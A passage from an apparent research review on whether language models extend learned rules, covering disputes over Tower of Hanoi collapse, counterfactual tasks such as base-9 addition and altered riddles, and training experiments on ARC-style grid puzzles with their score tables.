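Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, that the experiments' design caused the collapse. Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens, but the models were limited to 64,000. The table also shows the chance of a perfect solution at two illustrative, constant levels of accuracy per move.

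| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Some River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had used these puzzles and counted the models' answers to them as failures.

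Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to estimate it reliably. The result suggests that the models could state a rule that works for 15 discs, even though they could not list all the moves. They had probably seen this standard exercise many times, so they may have recalled the method rather than worked it out.

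The output limit does not explain most of the collapse. Lawsen acknowledges that a 12-disc solution fits within 64,000 tokens, and most models failed with fewer than nine discs. He suggests that they stopped early by choice, and cites one model's statement that it would cut its list short "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 100, when the list would have filled only about 1,000 tokens. They later revised their paper to remove the impossible crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion.

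DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight discs when rerun with the randomness in its word choice switched off. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but not slips in general, since the most likely next token can still be wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. This is harder to explain by a constant rate of slips, which would put the first error at about the same move however many discs there are. Shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles may have contributed to the earlier failures.

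### What later experiments settled

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. To keep answers short in Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth endlessly.

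The researchers conclude that the models have weaknesses beyond the limit on output. They are right that the limit is not the only problem, but splitting the answer into parts does not stop errors from adding up. The model still had to make 255 correct moves to solve the eight-disc puzzle, and one wrong move in any part could ruin the attempt.

The results for River Crossing were very different. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with puzzles that used a boat for two, which include the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

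A puzzle with 100 pairs can be easier than one with five because the boat is bigger. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating this until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates anyone from their own agent. With a boat for three, this routine is impossible, and few sequences of moves work. The number of moves therefore measures how long a solution is, but is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

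Raju and Netrapalli tested whether models could fail at Tower of Hanoi through execution errors alone. They numbered the ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and asked for only the first *c* moves. The prompt also gave a simple recipe for choosing which disc to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as *c* grew, and the drop matched the curve expected from accumulating errors. Other kinds of failure could produce a similar curve, but the recipe meant that the models did not have to work out a plan.

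The same study also gives a reason not to blame every loss of accuracy on slips. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added increasingly long numbers, its accuracy did not follow the curve at all. The researchers suspected that it used different methods for different lengths. When they made it work digit by digit in a fixed way, the curve fitted. If they are right, enlarging a problem can change a model's method as well as the number of steps it must carry out.

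The original dispute was partly about the meaning of "reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out a known procedure as part of reasoning, while Lawsen treats listing thousands of moves as typing rather than reasoning. The results come from models from 2024 and 2025, and the puzzle size at which a model's accuracy collapses will probably change faster than the reasons for the collapse.

### Telling a lost rule from a slip

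The most direct way to check whether a model has found a puzzle's rule is to ask for the rule as a program that can run on grids of any size. For "recolour the tallest bar", a researcher could ask for both a program and the finished grid, then run the program on grids of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 cells. If the program solves both but the model's own large grids contain scattered wrong cells, the model had the rule and made mistakes writing out the grid. If the program works only on small grids, the model's rule was too narrow. The puzzle should be unfamiliar, because a model may have memorised the program for a well-known puzzle such as Tower of Hanoi.

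Allowing tools tests something similar and is closer to how many people use models. Shojaee and colleagues object that a model can use a tool without understanding the problem, and could reproduce a stored solution to a well-known puzzle. Results with and without tools measure different things, so they belong in separate columns, as do ARC-AGI-3 scores with different harnesses.

Scoring each step shows where a long solution goes wrong. Sinha and colleagues distinguish task accuracy, which requires every step so far to be right, from step accuracy, which requires only that each step follow correctly from the one before. Suppose a model keeping a running total adds 7 to 20 and writes 28, then adds 5 and writes 33. The final total is wrong, but the second addition is right. A model that has learned the rule but occasionally makes a mistake should have high step accuracy even when its task accuracy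 is close to zero.

Step accuracy can also fall because earlier mistakes are still in the text, as the experiment with altered records showed. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model a correct position from the middle of a puzzle and asking only for the next move. *LEAD* (2026) uses this kind of prompt for Tower of Hanoi. A model that almost always finds the right move in a ten-disc puzzle has a rule that extends to ten discs, even if it fails when it has to make all 1,023 moves in a row.

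High accuracy on single steps can be enough to solve very long puzzles if the system corrects the remaining errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each step to a separate run of a model, discards suspicious answers, and repeats the question until one answer leads by a set number of votes. It completed a task of more than a million steps, about the length of Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, without a mistake. In a simplified case where each answer is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and only one wrong answer is possible, a system that requires a four-vote lead would choose the wrong answer about once in 100 million steps.

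Taking a vote among a model's repeated answers works only if the model is usually right. If it applies the wrong rule to larger puzzles, most of its votes will go to the same wrong answer, and asking again will not help.

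## Experiments that change the rule itself

Enlarging a puzzle tests how far a model can extend a rule it has already learned. Researchers can also replace a familiar rule with a new one and check whether the model follows it. Training on the old rule then makes mistakes more likely, because the answer the model learned to give is now wrong.

### Familiar tasks with one convention replaced

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one convention in each. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an output under conditions *w*, which people normally take for granted, such as the use of base 10 in addition. A counterfactual variant keeps the general procedure but changes *w*.

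In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Addition in base 9 uses the same method children learn at school, except that the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. The units give 7 + 2, which is nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and their sum is 81, or 9².

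A problem tests the new rule only if the old rule gives a different answer. The sum 21 + 34 would be useless for this experiment, because no column carries and the answer is therefore 55 in both bases.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the new convention. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one. The number after 28 is 30, so a model that answers 29 is still using base 10.

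The table shows how GPT-4 did on six of the tasks when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered convention | Usual version | Altered version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
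| Give objects' coordinates from compass directions | Directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a trio in the card game SET | Exactly two cards share a number | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

These scores are from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and are now out of date. Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and with 400 openings GPT-4's 53.6% is barely distinguishable from that. GPT-4 could always say where the swapped pieces stood, but it could not reliably work out which moves were now legal.

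Guessing would score almost nothing on base-9 addition. Adding as if the numbers were in base 10 would also score almost nothing, judging by Anthropic's Claude, which scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 when it answered directly. GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is therefore good evidence that some of its skill at addition carried over to the new base, even though most of its accuracy did not.

In the addition task, GPT-4's accuracy depended more on how common the new base was than on how close it was to base 10. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. In the task with compass directions, it scored 71% when north and south were swapped, a change that may have been familiar because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down. A model can therefore pass a test with an altered rule because its training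 included that rule too.

Worked examples closed much of the gap. With 16 of them in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that each further example was helping less. The improvement still matters for ARC because every ARC task comes with demonstrations. A model that does badly when a new rule is only described may do much better when the prompt also shows the rule applied. The examples also included the working, so they may have taught GPT-4 a procedure as well as clarifying the rule.

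Models that did better on the usual version of a task mostly did better on the altered version too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks are still useful. This pattern no longer holds when scores on the usual version are close to 100%. GPT-3.5 scored 99.0% in base 10, slightly higher than GPT-4, but only 9.8% in base 9. Model rankings also reversed in some cases. Google's PaLM-2 scored 84% with the usual compass directions, which was lower than GPT-4, but when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees, PaLM-2 scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 9%.

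The size of a drop is hard to interpret if the new version is harder in itself. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. A task about recalling notes from famous melodies was altered to ask for the melody in another key, and a solver who remembers only the original key has to find the note and then transpose it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as the opposite one, that some changes are easy to undo. They made premises false by swapping words, such as "headphones" for "dogs", and a model could swap the words back and solve the familiar problem. GPT-4's fairly small drop on the logic task may therefore overstate how well it reasons from false premises.

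### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers have argued more over altered alphabets. The dispute began with a 2023 study by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who gave letter-string analogies to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Without any solved examples, GPT-3 beat the students' average on most problem types. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

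Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They made versions of the problems that the training data were less likely to contain, with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did worse on them. They also gave the problems to people, but only to confirm that the problems were sound, and did not treat the comparison as evidence about GPT-3's reasoning.

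Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets of symbols in a fixed order. Each prompt listed the whole alphabet, even when it was the ordinary one. On the simplest problems, the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply when the alphabet changed, while people's accuracy stayed high. On problems that combined several complications, such as doubled letters in reverse order, people and models both did poorly with every alphabet.

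Their human baseline also differed from the one in the 2023 study. With the ordinary alphabet, the 263 people they recruited online did better on the simplest problems than the Los Angeles students had. Whether a model "beats humans" can therefore depend on which humans took the test and how the researchers ran it.

Webb and colleagues answered an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They tested whether the difficulty lay in counting through the unfamiliar alphabet rather than in analogy. Using one shuffled alphabet, they wrote problems in which the letters moved one place along it and problems in which they moved two. Ninety-nine people attempted the first kind and 97 others attempted the second.

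People clearly outperformed GPT-4 when it had to answer directly. When it could run code, the difference was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to and used it only to find the letters' positions. Its mistakes also resembled people's. About 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

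However, the experiment does not isolate counting. GPT-4 had to give only its answer without code, but could also write out its reasoning with code, which may have helped by itself. Because Webb and colleagues graded these longer answers by hand, they used only 120 problems. At 70% accuracy, for example, the standard error would be about 4 points, so GPT-4 could have been somewhat worse than people without the test detecting it.

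Some of Lewis and Mitchell's other results are hard to explain by counting. They asked the models which letter came before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and the models usually answered correctly. A simple successor problem requires little more than identifying the next letter, although the solver also has to notice that the given letters are in order.

They also tested digit matrices, which are text versions of Raven-style puzzles. The models' accuracy fell sharply when the missing cell was no longer always at the bottom right, even though this change requires no counting through an unfamiliar list. People's accuracy did not change. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the accuracy of either group. A third test asked which story was most analogous to another. The order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

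Counting probably explains part of the failure on shuffled alphabets, but these models had other weaknesses. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning. We can therefore infer little from their results about what a current reasoning model can do when it can write out its working.

### Classic puzzles with changed answers

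In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven newer models, six commercial and five open, using 25 classic riddles and logic problems. They wrote 149 variants, changing details so that the well-known answer no longer applied.

In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants all go clockwise and cannot collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

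In another riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room on fire, a room of armed killers and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. The variant changes three years to three days, and a model still replied that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

Many of the variants are easier than the originals, so extra work cannot explain failures on those variants, as it might in base 9. The leading models solved nearly all the original puzzles, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and the open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

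Reasoning before answering probably accounts for some of the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed 48 variants that o3 solved, while o3 failed only three that GPT-4o solved. But both models failed 57 others.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the repetition of an outdated solution "phantom recall". They say that phantom recall and over-elaboration dominated the errors, but give no figure for either. Their detailed breakdown classifies individual reasoning steps, for example as unsupported assumptions, and does not count how many wrong answers matched the stock solution. The share of wrong answers that matched it would be the best measure of how often models followed the old rule instead of the new one.

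Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, with instructions to read the problem twice, list the information in it, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Accuracy rose for all five open models, by between 4.7 points (Llama 3.1, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%). They report an improvement of about 10% for the commercial models. Some of the failures were therefore due to inattention to the text, but most persisted despite a direct warning.

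The scores probably understate what the models could do, because some variants are odd or ambiguous. The ants in the altered puzzle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model wrote that it took this to mean they randomly pick a direction. A teacher might well read a student's question the same way. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or wetting its fur. The official answer is that the dog is bald, and the graders accepted only answers that matched the key, even if another explanation was plausible.

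Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also say that people do much better than the models on the variants. But their human evaluators graded the models' answers and did not take the test themselves, so the size of that advantage is unclear.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have improved, but GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake in 2026 when it took an ARC-AGI-3 game for Breakout. A puzzle that closely resembles a familiar one can be harder than an entirely new one, because a model may too quickly treat it as the familiar puzzle and fail.

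### Invented languages

All the changes so far alter something the model knows. In September 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues went further by testing models on their invented languages, which the models knew only from a description. They used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama (a base model, not further trained to follow instructions) and Qwen3 both with and without its reasoning mode. Each of these five set-ups produced 50 outputs per rule.

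In one group of tasks, the researchers tested whether models would use rare letter pairs merely because the prompt contained them. The first prompt asked for an ordinary English story. The second listed rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and the third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, with surrounding text removed.

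| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen3, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare pairs listed, ordinary story | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

Exposure to the letter pairs had a small effect, while the instruction to use them had a very large one. For Llama, the researchers could not reliably distinguish the two. Most of the models followed the instruction, but writing strange letter pairs is a loose test of a rule because many different stories would pass.

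In another group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb after each verb and mark the added verb with the ending *-qw*. When the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, every model chose verbs less similar to the originals. Related words usually appear close together in ordinary writing, so this change went against a strong pattern.

The translation tasks were stricter because they had an answer key. In one, the first language marks the past with *-qw*, the present with *-jx* and the future with *-kz*. The second language uses *-jx* for the past, *-kz* for the present and *-qw* for the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. This task combined about 15 such requirements, and all the models' answers came closer to the key than random strings did. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the key exactly.

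A harder version had about 17 requirements, and its correct answers were mostly numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale of character-sequence match where 1 is perfect, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, while GPT-4o fell to 0.06 and OLMo and Llama to 0. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of familiar forms, although the harder task also had more requirements.

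The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But random strings are a weak baseline for the translations, because an answer that copied the right word-stems and ignored the change of tense would also beat a random string. A stronger test would compare each answer with one that follows every rule except the rule being tested. This objection does not apply to Qwen3's exact matches.

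### Altering one mechanism in a grid puzzle

*CausalARC* makes controlled rule changes to puzzles like those in ARC. Each task comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each feature of the puzzle depends on other features and on chance. Researchers can change one equation and leave the rest alone.

These experiments provide three kinds of evidence, which an invented version of "recolour the tallest bar" can illustrate. Suppose three bars have randomly chosen heights of 3, 7 and 5, and the rule is to paint the tallest one red.

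- **Observation.** The solver sees the grid as it came out, with the second bar red.
- **Intervention.** The puzzle-maker fixes the third bar's height at 9 and draws the other heights afresh. If they come out as 4 and 2, the third bar is red.
- **Counterfactual.** The puzzle-maker keeps the original draw and asks how that same grid would have looked if the third bar had been 9 cells high. The heights are 3, 7 and 9, so the third bar is red and the second is not.

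The other two grids show that the rule doesn't paint the middle bar, a possibility that the first grid alone leaves open. *CausalARC* gives language models this kind of evidence as demonstrations in the prompt, and can also have them reason about a counterfactual themselves.

As a proof of concept, the study tested four uses of the tasks: abstract reasoning after brief extra training on each task, counterfactual reasoning from demonstrations, writing programs that solve the task, and discovering which features cause which. Performance varied heavily between models and between tasks for the same model. The design is more useful than these first results for studying changed parameters, because a researcher who changes one mechanism knows exactly what the new correct answer is.

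### Comparing models with people

People find altered conventions harder too. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, people did worse when the letters moved two places along the shuffled alphabet than when they moved one. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but expected that people might do worse under a tight time limit and recover with time to think and revise. A drop in a model's score can therefore show how the model differs from people only if people have attempted the same problems.

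One simple measure subtracts the human drop from the model's drop:

(model, usual − model, altered) − (people, usual − people, altered).

If people fell from 99% to 80% on Wu and colleagues' addition problems (an invented figure), GPT-4's drop of about 60 points would exceed theirs by about 40. Subtracting the human drop removes difficulty that affects both groups, such as the extra digits in base 9, and some of the effect of practice, because people have used base 10 all their lives. A difference of zero would mean that the model depends on familiar conventions about as much as people do, not that it can apply the rule equally well under any convention.

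People and models also have to work under the same conditions. People who can see the shuffled alphabet on a screen, point at its letters and take their time have an advantage over a model that must answer immediately, but a model that runs code has an advantage over people who count by eye. Researchers could let both write out their steps, or give both a tool that finds a letter's position.

Wrong answers can be more informative than accuracy scores. For 27 + 62 in base 9, the answer 89 means the solver stayed in base 10. The answer 90 suggests the solver carried at nine in the units column but not in the next, since base 9 has no digit 9. Two models could each solve 40% of such sums, one making mostly the first mistake and the other mostly the second. The first would need to stop applying the familiar base-10 rule, while the second already applies the base-9 rule in some columns and would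 need to do so consistently.

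## Training experiments in which the training data are known

Developers keep the training data of most commercial models secret, so researchers who enlarge a puzzle's grid don't know how the new puzzle differs from the ones the model was trained on. If they train a model themselves, they can train it only on small grids and then test it on large ones.

Some experiments fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on chosen examples. The researchers know exactly what they added, but usually not what the model had learned before. Training a model from scratch removes that uncertainty, though the resulting model can do little except solve puzzles. Both methods are expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

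### Generating puzzles with ARC-TGI

These experiments need many puzzles with the same rule, and the ARC-TGI generators of Lehmann and colleagues can supply them. Of the 461 generators, 180 imitate tasks from ARC-Mini, 215 from ARC-AGI-1 and 66 from ARC-AGI-2.

Each generator draws random input grids, applies the family's rule to get the outputs, and assembles the pairs into demonstrations and a test. It then checks the puzzle as a whole and starts again if, for example, a colour appears only in the test grid.

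An automatic check reruns each puzzle's code to confirm the stored answers. The check cannot catch a program that implements the wrong rule, so people also inspected samples and corrected the generators over 14 months. The researchers have not yet measured how well people solve the generated puzzles. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least one puzzle in 190 of the 200 families they gave it, so few of those families can be impossible.

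Lehmann and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 50 generated puzzles from each of 200 families, then tested them on new puzzles from the same families. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 8% to 16% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 6% to 17%, but Qwen3-8B's fell from 9% to 6%. The reported percentage differences imply that, after this training, Phi-4 scored about 8% and Llama about 5% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each scored about 3% when fine-tuned on the original ARC-AGI-1 training tasks instead. The generated puzzles therefore prepared these two models better for unfamiliar rules, perhaps only because there were far more of them.

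### Small grids, large grids

Nishat and colleagues used the same generators to fine-tune three small models. Qwen3-1.7B is a decoder-only model, the usual design for language models, which processes the prompt and answer as one continuous text. T5Gemma, with about 2 billion parameters, has separate parts for processing the prompt and generating the answer. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but uses only 2.7 billion of them for each token.

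Of more than 1,000 runs, 624 were used to find good training settings. The best settings differed between models, and T5Gemma's accuracy was near zero at the higher learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each example changes the model). A model can therefore appear unable to learn a rule because its trainers chose the wrong settings.

For the experiment on grid size, the researchers trained one version of each model on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells and another on larger grids. Both training sets contained 50 puzzles from each of the same 123 families. The tests used 20 new puzzles from each of 118 of these families.

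| Model | Training grids | Small test grids | Large test grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Small | 68.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Large | 51.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Small | 53.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Large | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| T5Gemma | Small | 64.4% | 5.9% |
| T5Gemma | Large | 45.0% | 33.9% |

Qwen3-1.7B's score fell when the grid size changed between training and testing, even though the rules stayed the same. After training on small grids, it scored 68.5% on small grids but 24.3% on large ones. The drop was much smaller after training on large grids, from 65.0% on large grids to 51.4% on small ones.

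Large grids may also be harder regardless of training, so it is fairer to compare the two versions of a model on the same test. On large grids, the version trained on the wrong size scored lower than the other by 40.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 29.7 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 28.0 for T5Gemma. On small grids, the gaps were 17.1, 16.7 and 19.4 points, respectively.

This comparison also explains why the T5Gemma trained on large grids did better on small ones, which Nishat and colleagues present as an exception to the pattern. The small grids were easier for it, but it still did far worse on them than the version trained on small grids, so the change of size hurt it as well.

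These gaps are too big to be explained by which puzzles happened to be chosen. In a related test, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy varied between families with a standard deviation of 35 points, which would give an average over 118 families a standard error of about 3 points. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random starting points, so smaller differences between the models are less certain.

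It is harder to tell whether the models lost the rule on large grids or made mistakes writing out the answer. Qwen3-1.7B's errors on small grids are unlikely to be mostly copying slips, because in the related test it solved over 80% of puzzles in about 50 of 191 families and almost none in many others. Still, if they were all independent slips, a grid with four times as many cells would lower its accuracy from 68.5% to about 22% (0.685⁴), close to the 24.3% it scored. The version trained on large grids reached 65%, so a model this small can write out large grids, but practice with long answers may be part of what the other version lacked. The researchers counted only exact matches. The number of wrong cells in each failed grid would help show whether the models lost the rule or made copying mistakes.

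### More practice and other ways of answering

Training on more puzzle families raised accuracy, but unevenly. The researchers increased the number of families in training from 60 to 193, with 50 puzzles from each, and always tested on the same 50 families. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 39.3% to 51.6%, Qwen1.5-MoE from 39.1% to 45.0% and T5Gemma from 7.5% to 13.0%. Qwen3-1.7B improved on only 19 of the 50 families. Its total amount of training also tripled, so the gain may have come from more training rather than a greater variety of rules. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of families at 200 and raised the number of puzzles per family from 10 to 100. Accuracy stayed low on many hard families and fell on some.

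Training the models to write a program that produces the grid, instead of the grid itself, also raised accuracy, from 44.3% to 52.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 33.7% to 59.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 0% to 16.1% for T5Gemma. The models may have been able to express rules that they could not carry out cell by cell. But the training programs also spell out each rule, and a model may recall most of the program for a familiar family. Running the programs on grids larger than those in training would test this, but the study reports no such result.

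Going from one demonstration to four also helped two models and hurt a third. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 36.7% to 51.9% and Qwen1.5-MoE from 20.1% to 30.6%, but T5Gemma fell from 43.6% to 23.4%. Extra demonstrations make the rule clearer but also lengthen the prompt, and T5Gemma has the lowest limit on prompt length of the three. Its decline therefore seems more likely to come from difficulty with long inputs than with rules, although the experiment cannot confirm this.

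The steepest drop came on the original ARC-AGI evaluation tasks, which are higher on the ladder of held-out tests.

| Model | Best score on practised families | Best score on ARC-AGI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 32.8% | 2.75% |
| T5Gemma | 21.1% | 2.0% |

Even these low ARC-AGI scores are biased upward, because the researchers tested each model at several points in training and reported the highest result. Qwen3-1.7B solved 12 of 400 tasks (3.0%) after three passes through the training data, 1 (0.25%) after ten and 14 (3.5%) after 25. More training on the generated families did not steadily improve performance on other puzzles.

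Nishat and colleagues conclude that accuracy on practised families only weakly predicts performance on other tasks, but say their study "does not establish the absence of abstract reasoning". Exact-match scores do not show how a model reached its answers, and the ARC-AGI tasks were harder as well as new. The experiment on grid size is better evidence about robustness because the rules stayed the same. It shows that a model can solve two thirds of the puzzles at the sizes it has practised but only a quarter at larger sizes.

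### Retraining only the input layer

Yun and colleagues used fine-tuning to re-examine Gendron and colleagues' finding that language models without any adaptation did poorly on a range of abstract puzzles. Gendron and colleagues had concluded that the models were not strong abstract reasoners. Yun and colleagues got similarly low scores with LLaMA2-7B, which scored 12.9% on text versions of Raven-style matrices, where guessing gives 12.5%, and 26.4% on ACRE, where guessing gives 33.3%.

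In ACRE, the solver works out which objects turn on a light. Suppose that a brown cube turns it on, and the brown cube together with a blue cylinder does too. The effect of the cylinder alone is then unknown, because the cube could have turned on the light by itself.

The researchers then retrained only the model's embedding layer, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers for the later layers to process. Accuracy on ACRE and the matrices became nearly perfect, about as high as when they retrained the whole network. Accuracy on ARC stayed low either way, which they attribute to the complexity and length of the tasks.

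To find out what the new input layer had learned, the researchers trained it first on matrices with one shape per panel, then on a few examples of matrices with more complicated layouts. After the first stage, training on 80 examples of a new layout gave results competitive with training on all 8,000. But the first stage helped almost as much when they shuffled its answers so that no rule connected them to the puzzles. Most of the benefit therefore came from adapting to the words in the puzzles. Without the shuffled answers for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken the fast learning on new layouts for transfer of a rule.

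The near-perfect score on the matrices has another weakness. The researchers knew that the original RAVEN dataset has flawed answer choices, but they used it to match the earlier study. This flaw does not affect the ACRE result.

These experiments give reason to doubt that a low score without adaptation shows a lack of abstract reasoning. The same later layers that had failed could support nearly perfect answers once the input suited them. Yun and colleagues compare this to a database that accepts queries in only one language, a limit that does not show that its rules aren't abstract. They also acknowledge that success after retraining may not amount to general abstract reasoning, and that the new input layer may have done some task-specific work. Tuning for one dataset also does not necessarily help with another.

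A model that needs a new input layer for each kind of task is still less robust in practice. Yun and colleagues distinguish this practical concern from the question of whether models reason as people do, and argue that researchers should not expect to resolve both with one experiment.

### Familiar and harder rules in CellARC

*CellARC* (Lžičař, 2025) uses puzzles generated from one-dimensional cellular automata. An automaton is a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. The solver sees five examples of a row before and after an update, then has to update a new row.

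Suppose the colours are 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is to add each cell to its two neighbours and take the remainder after dividing by 3. If the ends of the row are joined, 0120 becomes 1002. There are 27 possible groups of three neighbouring cells, and the examples may not include all of them. A solver that has found the rule can work out the missing cases, but one that only remembers the groups in the examples has to guess.

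The training set has 95,317 puzzles. One test set, called "interpolation", has puzzles of the same difficulty as those in training. The other, "extrapolation", has the hardest puzzles, in which the examples show fewer of the groups needed and the automata behave chaotically. The scores are the percentage of correct cells, so a partly correct row earns credit, unlike in ARC. The transformers in the table are the same general type of network as language models, but they have only about 10 million parameters, and Lžičař trained them from scratch.

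| Solver | Test puzzles per set | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common colour | 1,000 | 50.4% | 28.2% |
| Lookup of groups seen in the examples | 1,000 | 52.5% | 29.8% |
| Transformer, examples in the prompt | 1,000 | 51.0% | 28.3% |
| Transformer, learned code for each puzzle | 1,000 | 58.0% | 32.4% |
| The same transformer | 100 | 61.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 100 | 62.3% | 48.1% |

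Most of the better transformer's 25.6-point drop between the two tests reflects differences between the test sets, because a program that learns no rule and fills every cell with the most common colour dropped 22.2 points. The transformer's lead over this program shrank from 7.6 points to 4.2. The version that read its examples in the prompt barely beat the program on either set, so it had learned little that could generalise.

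The gap also widened as the transformers grew, from 21.2 points for the smallest to 25.6 for the largest. The largest still beat the smallest by 7.2 points on the familiar puzzles and 2.8 on the hard ones, so the wider gap does not mean that larger models became less reliable.

GPT-5 and the better transformer scored almost the same on the 100 familiar puzzles, but GPT-5 was 20 points ahead on the hard ones. A developer who compared only the first scores would have missed this difference. The result is clearer for the transformer than for GPT-5, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 had trained on cellular automata, a common subject in computer science.

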